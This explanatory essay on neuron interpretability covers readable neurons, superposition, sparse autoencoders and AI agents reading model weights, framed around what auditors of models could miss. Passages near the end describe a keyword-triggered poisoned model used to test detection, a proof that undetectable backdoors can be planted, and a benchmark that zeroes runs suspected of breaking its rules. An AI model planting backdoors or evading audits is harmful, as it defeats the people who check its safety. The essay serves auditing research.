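Cammarata's best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he now reads as a detector of V shapes. A label that fits only the pictures it came from proves little, so this one has to be tested on pictures of other things. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face does not. He counted about a hundred similar neurons in the same model, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. He says he can often make sense of a puzzling neuron by asking how he would describe it without groups of nouns.

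InceptionV1 also supplied the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

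Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* in place of superposition. During training, he argues, a neuron extends from its first meaning to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. In another case, which thezvi quotes from the essay, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" also responded to strings of Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

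Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should pack more unrelated things into each one. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and says that this did not happen. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original model. He says that with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

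This result concerns the retrained networks, whose weights differ from those of the model researchers had been studying. It suggests that the old last layer was messy because of the architecture, not a shortage of neurons. It does not show that anyone overlooked a readable last layer in the original, which Cammarata agrees is messy. He also retrained the original architecture and saw its least readable neurons spread into neighbouring concepts, not arbitrary ones, as they developed. The new reading of the V-shape neuron is a late discovery in the strict sense, because that neuron had been in the original model all along.

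The same is true of his result for GPT-2 XL, whose weights date from late 2019. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now reckons that about 70 per cent of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. Chance alone puts a margin of about 4 points on either side of that figure:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

The margin of error accounts only for the random sampling of the 500 neurons. It doesn't account for the possibility that another judge would sort them differently, which is probably a bigger source of error.

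His most widely quoted estimate is for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the audit preliminary and says the exact figures depend on the cutoffs used, above all on how many weak activations are counted. For example, one neuron's strong activations concern the Titanic, while its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. He included a number partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

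### Why 1.7 per cent and 70 per cent do not compare

As thezvi points out, the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The 90 per cent figure is for a newer model, and it counts poles, whereas the 2023 project counted whole neurons. The apparent rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent is on the same model.

Even for GPT-2 XL alone, the two figures measure different things. In 2023 a neuron passed if a short text written by GPT-4 predicted its activations well enough. In 2026 it passed if Cammarata and his tools judged that it had one main meaning. The "do it yourself" neuron counts as having one main meaning with offshoots, but a label such as "the letters iy" would wrongly predict that it doesn't activate on "do it yourself", which would lower its score. A neuron can therefore pass the newer test and fail the older one even if nobody has learned anything new about it.

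A fair comparison would score new explanations of the same neurons with the 2023 method or, better, with the two-way test that Huang and colleagues designed. The gap between 1.7 and 70 reflects both better tools and a more lenient question, and until someone makes this comparison, no one can say how much each contributes.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the same test of readability to two kinds of model, though neither is GPT-2 XL or InceptionV1. GPT-4o-mini, a small AI system, described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, as half of them did. Neurons from a model that allows only a few of them to be active at once scored 0.866. This was 43 per cent better than neurons from an ordinary model of equal quality, which must therefore have scored about 0.61, where guessing would score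 0.5. The low score for ordinary neurons is evidence against the idea that they were readable all along. But GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one might have found descriptions that it missed.

### Neurons against learned features

The claim that neurons are usable as they stand was not new when Cammarata's essay appeared in October. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from raw MLP neurons can be as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. They used this to trace circuits without training a second network. Cammarata went further by offering an explanation of why neurons are usable and by challenging superposition.

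*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Both authors have ties to Anthropic, which has done much to popularise learned dictionaries. They examined 13 published transcoders, which imitate MLP blocks as Goodfire's did, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, as does each neuron when strongly active. They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They called a feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions each had a similarity above about 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

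Neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries, but in late layers they accounted for over half of all feature activations. In the Gemma models, this share rose with size, from 57.9 per cent in the smallest to 82.8 per cent in the largest. Researchers had trained the dictionaries to find an alternative to neurons, but the dictionaries largely reproduced them. Early layers had few neuron features. One explanation the paper offers is that early neurons are more polysemantic.

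The remaining features looked less trustworthy because they matched the underlying MLP block poorly and varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. According to the paper's summary, only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but its counts support this better for small dictionaries than for large ones. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 reappeared, and fewer than half of those (10,500) were neuron features.

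Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced an MLP block with only its most active neurons, about 50 for each word or word fragment, plus a small trained correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did. Without the correction, the neurons did worse. Transcoders were also much better at narrow concepts. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, a transcoder feature responded to the intended phrase about 76 per cent of the time, and single neurons almost never did.

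When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. When they sampled texts from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores. A neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent groups, which fits Cammarata's account of neurons that have one strong meaning and various offshoots. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore miss most of what the neuron responds to.

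### How many neurons a model needs at once

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis" by Curt Tigges and colleagues, followed in November 2026. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the companion's test of sparsity. For each word or word fragment, the Goodfire team kept the most active neurons in every layer, set the others to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. When the team kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, the prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. They did not set any neurons to zero in one expert that is always active.

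inneratom-ai objected that these sparsity figures all came from one model, and repeated the exercise on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study fixed the permitted rise in error at the same 2.9 per cent and asked how many neurons each model needed. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word rose about twentyfold. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models.

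| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per word or word fragment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also found that the model Goodfire used looked less sparse once the always-active expert was included. It then kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent when all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed to respond to very specific words partly because the router had already sorted the words. When a simple clustering program sorted the words instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on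 the model Goodfire used. The work is a first post by a pseudonymous group that invited Goodfire to correct it, so it deserves some caution.

The study measures the amount of reading involved, not whether each neuron has a single meaning. A model could use few neurons per word, each with ten unrelated meanings, or many neurons with one meaning each. The experiment therefore can't fully support the post's title, and inneratom-ai says that a test of the 90 per cent estimate is still to come. If 3 per cent of the 286,000 neurons were not understood, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, some 8,600 unexplained neurons would help produce every word. This figure applies one model's rate to another, so it indicates only the scale of the problem.

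### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Evžen Wybitul, quoted by thezvi, observed that the most excited reactions came from OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, said the work was fine. Gao had worked with Cammarata on the 2023 project.

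The essay partly answers Nanda. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on the definition of "one thing" and doubts that it matters much. He argues that the reason several things share a neuron is more important. A researcher can study the neuron as it is if they share it because they are similar, but has to untangle the network first if they share it only because they rarely occur together.

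This is a good reply for someone who wants to know how networks learn, but it helps an auditor less. The label "detects iy" fairly describes where the neuron on "do it yourself" began, but it would mislead anyone who used it to tell when the neuron is active. An auditor has to know about a second meaning even if it is related to the first. The relation may also be obvious only in hindsight. An ingenious reader can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a new label should predict new cases before anyone accepts it. The V-shape reading has passed a few informal checks of this kind. For the 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the 70 per cent figure is so far Cammarata's own assessment.

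Whether superposition is wrong in general also remains open. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers some theoretical support for Cammarata's side. It proves that the most efficient code has one meaning per neuron if activations cannot be negative and using them takes energy. But the proof does not apply directly to models such as Qwen3, because their neurons do take negative values, which is also why Cammarata had to count two poles for each neuron. A month after his essay, Barez and colleagues still described individual neurons as often polysemantic and preferred to analyse features spread over many of them.

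The researchers agree more than their argument suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results and Cammarata's both indicate that the strongest activations of neurons in the later layers of recent models are much easier to read than the field assumed, and Arora and colleagues had already shown that neurons can serve as the parts of a circuit. These findings are compatible with Nanda's main worry, that nobody can guarantee a complete picture. Independent checks should also become easier, because in November Neuronpedia, a site for browsing the insides of models, used its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), to announce data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

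### What an auditor would have overlooked

An auditor who trusted the accepted view in 2023 would not have studied most of GPT-2 XL's neurons individually. If the 70 per cent estimate is right, about 215,000 of them have one main meaning, but at most 5,200 of those were considered interpretable at the time. The auditor could therefore have interpreted at least 210,000 neurons then thought to be uninterpretable. It is unknown how many of them matter for safety, because these figures do not measure harm.

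The auditor would have lost less with a newer model and a learned dictionary. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a transcoder with 32,000 features contained a match for 78 per cent of the neurons, and one with about 256,000 features contained a match for 93 per cent. The auditor would therefore have seen most of those neurons anyway, as features. But the matching features were active only about a third as often as the neurons, so the auditor would have missed many of the weaker cases, where the offshoots are. Some of the transcoder's other features might also not have reappeared if the auditor had trained it again.

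The accepted reading also encouraged too much trust in the few neurons whose explanations had scored well. If an auditor had searched OpenAI's 2023 explanations for any mention of deception and found none, that would not have shown that GPT-2 XL had no neuron that responded to deception. Nearly every neuron's explanation had scored low, and even the best explanations left out, on average, half of the text that activated their neurons.

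## Were the tools missing, or did nobody look?

Two tests help to separate missing tools from inattention. The *tool test* is whether a method available when the model came out would have found the structure if someone had applied it. If not, even the most diligent audit at release would have missed it. The *attention test* is whether anyone applied a suitable method once it existed, and how much work the discovery then took. Years without a reported finding, followed by a quick discovery, suggest that nobody was looking.

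The tool test needs a limit on which methods count as available, since in principle someone could have invented any analysis of GPT-2's weights on the day OpenAI released them. It seems fair to count a method if it was practical to run and was either already in print or simple enough to set up in a few days. Practicality matters most for neurons. At ten minutes each, one person could read a sample of 500 neurons in about 83 hours, but all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take 51,200 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A researcher in late 2019 could therefore have estimated how many neurons have one main meaning, but could not have labelled them all.

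### The tests applied to the known cases

| Structure | Would a method available at release have found it? | What happened once a method existed | Likely cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias components in GPT-2 | No, though the statistics behind the method were old | Vig and colleagues adapted the method and used it at once | Tool |
| Indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small | No | The cruder patching of 2020 apparently went unused on it | Mixed |
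| Greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small | No | Hanna and colleagues published within six months | Mostly tool |
| Further greater-than features in GPT-2 small | No | Goodfire tried a new tool on an old question | Tool, if the features are real |
| Copy suppression in GPT-2 small | No, but the techniques existed by 2021 | Another team noticed the head while studying something else | Mixed |
| Helix for addition in GPT-J | In part: patching existed, but not the idea of looking for circles | Several teams approached it in steps | Missing idea |
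| Last-layer routing in GPT-2 small | Yes | Apparently nobody counted until Balogh did | Attention |
| V-shape neuron in InceptionV1 | Yes | Researchers looked and misread it | Misreading |
| Neurons with one main meaning in GPT-2 XL | For a sample, by hand | OpenAI searched every neuron in 2023 and could explain few | Mixed |

Only the routing neurons are a clear case of inattention. Balogh, working alone, needed nothing newer than counting.

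The helix is harder to classify. Anyone could have patched activations in GPT-J on the day it came out, but they would have had little reason to fit circles to the results until other researchers had found circular number representations in tiny models. For an auditor, a missing idea is much like a missing tool, because nobody can have an idea just by deciding to. A missing idea is easier to remedy, though, because trying a published idea on another model may take only days.

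The V-shape neuron fits neither explanation well. Researchers used the right method, which was to look at the pictures that activate the neuron. Cammarata had seen those pictures hundreds of times, but had no reason to doubt the accepted label. The same people would probably have reached the same answer after another month of study, though someone who had never seen the label might have done better in an hour.

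Cammarata's broader theory has a similar history. He says that recursive generalization, the idea that a neuron grows from its first meaning into related ones, first appeared in a now forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on. At the time he had not watched neurons develop during training, which has since become easier. The published idea went five years without follow-up, partly because it was neglected and partly because it was harder to check.

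Inattention can't explain the whole delay for GPT-2 XL, because OpenAI's 2023 project covered every neuron in the model. A small flaw in an automated method can make an orderly neuron look disorderly. Cammarata gives an example from his recent work, in which a tool assigned several unrelated functions to a neuron that responds to the Titanic. The tool considered only the text before each activation, and in many cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. However, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so examining a few hundred neurons by hand might have corrected the impression of disorder in 2023.

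### How sparse autoencoders work

From 2023, many researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders. In *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation with Josh Clymer of Redwood Research, Neel Nanda said they were what most people in the field were really excited about for a bit over a year.

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations $a$ from one place in a model and computes a much longer list $f$, from which it then tries to rebuild the original:

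$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d\,f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$, which has length 1, is that feature's direction. The matrices and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ start out random, and training adjusts them to make the following quantity small:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

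The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second penalizes every active feature, so training leaves most of them at zero for any given word. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the few strongest features for each word. Researchers then collect the texts that activate each feature and use them to label it, much as they once did with neurons.

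$L$ has no term for what the model's later layers do with the activations. The method assumes that the most economical description is also the one the model uses, which is false in some simple cases. Suppose that two features have directions at right angles and often occur together, each with strength 1. A dictionary with one entry for each feature rebuilds the pair perfectly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry that points halfway between them also rebuilds the pair perfectly, but with strength $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a separate entry for the combination. An auditor who watched only the entry for one of the two features would miss that feature whenever both were present.

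Nanda mentions a modified design, from a paper he supervised, that makes it harder for training to reach the sparsest possible code. He says this mostly removes the problems caused by sparsity.

### Why they disappointed

In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. They used *linear probes* for comparison. A researcher makes a probe by collecting activations from prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and finding the direction that best separates the two groups. Probes may pick up accidental patterns in the examples, such as a turn of phrase, and then fail on new prompts. Sparse autoencoder features that represented harmful intent itself should have avoided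 this problem. But the sparse autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also took little compute, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. The two studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

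These comparisons have a limitation for auditors, because training a probe requires labelled examples, which nobody has for a behaviour that is still unknown. Probes are better at detecting a known concept, but learned dictionaries were meant to list concepts researchers had not thought of. Nanda still regards sparse autoencoders as "a lot better than nothing" when a team is confused and needs new hypotheses.

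The dictionaries also have problems as lists of unknown concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one block of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the 131,000 features were shared between runs. The pattern held across several layers of three language models, and TopK autoencoders, which they describe as the state of the art, varied more between runs than the older design. They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations and should not be taken for a complete list of what the model uses.

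An auditor could train several dictionaries and search them all. This helps if each run misses different concepts at random, but not if every run misses the same rare one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some reason to fear that the dictionaries have large gaps. On artificial data whose true features were known in advance, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though the autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder than the artificial ones, but good reconstruction does not prove that a dictionary is complete. With a real model, an auditor can measure how well a dictionary reproduces the activations but has no list of true features to check it against.

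### How a popular tool can delay a discovery

Cammarata describes two ways to do interpretability. Researchers can study the network's own neurons and circuits, or they can train a second model to extract hypothesised features and study that model, "usually ignoring the original". The field took the second approach once neurons seemed unreadable.

Nanda told Clymer that he had wanted "pure and principled techniques" and so had neglected flawed but practical ones, such as trying to interpret the neurons. He said that interpreting neurons often fails but sometimes works well enough to be useful, and that he should have checked.

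Money and early success made sparse autoencoders harder to question. Astral Codex Ten says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first results of 2023. A new method can also look better than it is when it is compared only with weak alternatives. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that its authors wanted sparse autoencoders to win and "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they found a strong simple method to compare them with. Without that comparison, the strength of the simple method also goes unnoticed.

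Sparse autoencoders can account for only part of the delay, however. Before they became popular, researchers had already concluded that neurons were unreadable, and GPT-2 XL's weights had been available for almost four years when Bricken and colleagues published their dictionary in October 2023. Sparse autoencoders explain at most the three years after that. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, learned dictionaries also supplied some of the evidence for going back to neurons.

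### Few researchers and few models

The overlap between author lists suggests that this research community has been small. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who explained copy suppression, also worked on Google DeepMind's negative results. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark wrote the helix paper and also worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Cammarata helped to find the 2019 circuit behind the idea of superposition, started OpenAI's neuron project and then argued in 2026 that both had misled people. In these cases, the people who might have corrected a mistake were often the people who had made it, or their close colleagues. The cases are hand-picked, though, so they cannot show how many researchers there were.

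Researchers also studied only a few models. Cammarata calls InceptionV1 the early field's "model organism", biologists' term for a species, such as the fruit fly, that many laboratories study in place of others. GPT-2 small has played much the same role among language models, and five of the seven structures in the earlier table of delays are specific to it.

The likely reasons are practical. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, and its 124 million weights fit on an ordinary laptop. Patching each of its attention heads in turn takes 144 runs. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and about twelve times as many weights, so the same sweep takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. Every published result also makes the next one easier, because a new team can reuse the task, the code and the names of the parts.

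Despite all this work on the model, nobody reported the routing neurons for seven years. Much of the early research on GPT-2 small concerned attention heads, where a researcher can see directly which words a head attends to, and the indirect object circuit left out the MLP blocks. A famous model can therefore have parts that hardly anyone has examined. Readers of an audit likewise learn little from the number of hours auditors spent on a model unless the auditors also report which parts they examined and what they asked about them.

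### Whether AI labour removes the limit

If there are too few researchers, AI systems could do some of the work. Cammarata wants researchers to study networks directly and run experiments "at agentic scale", which means having large numbers of AI agents carry them out. He says he has found similarly readable neurons in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, where no human team could read more than a tiny fraction of the neurons by hand.

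On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators claimed in a blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had examined a small model's weights and worked out that the model played the video game Pong, Hindustan Times reported. Many interpretability methods depend on running a model on chosen inputs and recording what happens inside it. An AI system that could read weights directly might detect behaviour that no tester had thought to trigger.

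Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who was not involved, thinks Astra probably has this ability only because its training covered earlier experiments in which humans did the same thing. Hindustan Times cautions that the post covers only fairly simple examples and that fully understanding the most advanced models is still a long way off. The models in the post were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

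One detail of the work supports Barez. Astra multiplied weight matrices together to locate the attention heads that copy earlier text in some tiny language models. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had already published this method, although Takehi's team never mentioned it to Astra. If Barez is right, AI labour mostly lets auditors apply known methods in many more places, but doesn't yet give them new ones.

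Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the experiments in three days, starting the day after the post appeared. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in all 12 attempts, and both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights, so they were getting real information from the weights. Most of it came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board. If nothing ever appears on a square during training, the weights attached to it keep their small starting values, so the first layer becomes a rough map of where things happen, which a person can see in a simple heatmap.

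To test whether Astra could get beyond the map, the team trained networks on three new games. Astra missed details that an auditor would need to know. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it reported that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still and strike. For a game about a falling asteroid, it never identified a spaceship as the source of the bullets the asteroid must dodge.

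The result was similar for language models. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small models, one of which had been poisoned to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They told Astra that one model was poisoned and asked which. Astra chose correctly in 10 runs out of 10 when the poison was present throughout training, and in 7 out of 10 when it came at the end. Guessing would do at least as well as 7 out of 10 about 17 per cent of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. The test was also easier than a real audit, in which auditors have no clean version for comparison and aren't told that something is wrong.

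AI readers can also repeat human mistakes. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image-recognition networks, without any tools. Opus was accurate on local arithmetic. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, it found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the labels, Opus still found the two groups but misnamed every class it interpreted because it assumed the usual order. It also mistook a satellite-image network for one that classifies animal photographs, and labelled an output "frog" when the feature favouring that output responds most to trees. By its own account, it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. The study covers one AI model and mostly single runs, but the errors resemble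 the one made with the cat-and-car neuron, where people also settled for a familiar label.

Adding more AI readers would not obviously help with the hardest part of a clean audit, the claim that something is absent. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave AI agents 42 tasks on the weights of other networks. The best agent scored 0.93 out of 1 on the reading tasks. In another group of tasks, agents had to determine whether a network had never learned a skill or had the skill but was blocked from using it. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 on these, no better than guessing. The strongest reader, GPT-6.1-sol, scored 0.26, though the benchmark gives zero to any run suspected of breaking the rules until a person has reviewed it.

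### What more effort can achieve

How much an audit gains from extra work depends on which limit applies. Suppose that current tools can reveal a share $r$ of the structures an auditor would want to know about, and that each week of work has a chance $p$ of finding any one of those. After $n$ weeks, the expected share found is

$$r\,\big[1 - (1-p)^n\big]$$

With invented values of 0.6 for $r$ and 0.1 for $p$, auditors find 39 per cent of the structures in ten weeks, 53 per cent in twenty and 59 per cent in forty. Early on, attention is the limit, and more staff or more AI agents help a great deal. Later, the tools are the limit. Almost nothing new turns up, and no amount of effort gets past 60 per cent. The auditors cannot tell from their own findings that they have reached this ceiling, because discoveries would slow in the same way if $r$ were 1 and they had found nearly everything.

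The formula also overstates the value of repeated effort, because it treats each week as an independent chance. People who believed the cat-and-car neuron's label looked at it hundreds of times, but those looks were little more useful than a single one.

A better tool raises $r$, but only for the structures it suits. Goodfire has developed a method that splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. The company says the method can identify algorithms spread over several attention heads in a language model with 67 million weights. The search for the indirect object circuit treated each head as a single unit, so it could easily have missed such an algorithm, however long it went on. But a method for finding computations shared between heads may not help reveal a neuron's weaker meanings.

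Takehi's team found a similar limit when Astra tried to repair other models. A Russian-language news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), describes how Astra raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and Astra traced this habit to one direction in two layers and corrected it by changing 0.016 per cent of the weights. Astra did not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, because that model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. More AI labour of this sort would help an auditor find a dangerous behaviour with a local cause, like Qwen's repetition, but probably not one spread through the weights, like Gemma's mistakes.

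## Whether some structure is hard to find in principle

Researchers eventually found every structure in the tables above, so none of them was impossible to find. Although 85 months passed before Balogh described the routing neurons, counting was enough to find them. A long delay can show at most that a search takes a lot of work, and only if missing tools and inattention don't explain the delay.

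Structure in a model is hard to find *in principle* if every way of finding it, including ways nobody has thought of yet, takes more time or computing power than anyone could have. The definition includes this limit because everything in a downloaded model is open to inspection, and in theory one could settle any question about GPT-2's behaviour by running it on every possible text. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and reads up to 1,024 of them at a time, which allows about $10^{4814}$ texts of full length.

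Only theory and what remains unexplained after a serious attempt can help show whether some structure is hard to find in principle. Much remains unexplained. For example, the indirect object circuit failed its hardest test, and Balogh's account leaves out most of the one layer it covers. But weak tools or a search that stopped early would leave the same gaps, so a gap is weak evidence without some reason to expect it to last. It might last because the search takes too long, because several explanations fit equally well, or because the right explanation is too long for anyone to use.

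### The cost of searching

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, treat the search for circuits as a mathematical problem. In one version, an auditor has a network $M$ made of MLP layers, one input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and wants a set of neurons $C$ such that

$$|C| \le u \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) = M(x)$$

The chosen neurons must produce the model's output for that input when all the other neurons are removed. If no set that small exists, the auditor wants to know that too.

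Trying every set is hopeless even in a small network. A thousand neurons contain

$$\binom{1000}{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23}$$

different sets of ten, and a computer that checked a million sets a second would need about 8 billion years. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but computer scientists know of no method that finds one in every network without the running time exploding as networks grow. Most of them believe that no such method exists.

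The search is still hard if one looks only for small circuits. In a network of $n$ neurons, trying every set of ten takes roughly $n^{10}$ steps, and trying every set of twenty takes roughly $n^{20}$. A practical method would find a circuit of size $u$ in $f(u) \cdot n^c$ steps, where the exponent $c$ doesn't depend on $u$. Adolfi and colleagues show that, on standard assumptions, no method is this fast for all networks, even if the number of layers is also limited. Nor can any fast method guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

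An auditor also needs more than a circuit that works for one input. Finding a circuit that matches the model on every possible input is even harder, because running a candidate once no longer shows that it works. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why published circuits can match a model on test data but fail elsewhere.

Because a model can have backup components, like those in the indirect object circuit, an auditor may also need to check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any set of up to $k$ neurons. This is intractable in general too, but becomes manageable if the auditor checks only a small enough group of neurons.

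Some useful questions are easy to answer. Researchers can find neurons that are active on every example of a concept and inactive on every counterexample by checking each neuron. It's also easy to find a circuit that reproduces an output and contains at least one neuron essential to doing so. Researchers can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For a thousand neurons this takes at most a thousand steps, but the resulting circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a popular automated method, which removes components whose loss has little effect, is well suited to this easier problem. That would explain why it produces interesting circuits that are often larger than necessary or unreliable on new inputs.

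All these hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that any fast method must fail on some networks, but those networks may be very different from the ones that training produces. The one-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but existing programs solve many practical cases reasonably well.

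There may well be shortcuts for finding circuits in trained networks. Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small by following a few connections at a time, although there are about $10^{28}$ ways to pick 26 of the model's 144 heads. But the circuit was incomplete, and they were searching among heads, which are far fewer than neurons. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier than the worst case but think the evidence so far is against it. The experiments they cite mostly show existing methods returning unfaithful or inconsistent circuits, which bad methods would do on easy networks too. Their theorems also assume that the auditor already has a behaviour to explain, so they don't address how hard it is to notice a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

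In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with access to the weights. This matters if an auditor distrusts the developer. But ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, not to defeat inspection, so the proof gives no reason to think that the unexplained neurons in GPT-2 are undetectable.

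### Several explanations can fit the same network

A search can also find too many answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to let them list the candidate explanations. One network had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They found 85 circuits in it that each reproduced this behaviour perfectly. Those circuits had 45,543 possible interpretations as logical steps, an average of about 536 each. They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could carry it out, and found 159 perfect matches.

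Such ambiguity can arise when a neuron receives signals from two earlier neurons that are never active together. "Active if at least one of them is" and "active if exactly one of them is" then describe the neuron equally well, because they differ only when both earlier neurons are active. Each neuron like this doubles the number of possible descriptions of the network, so ten of them allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

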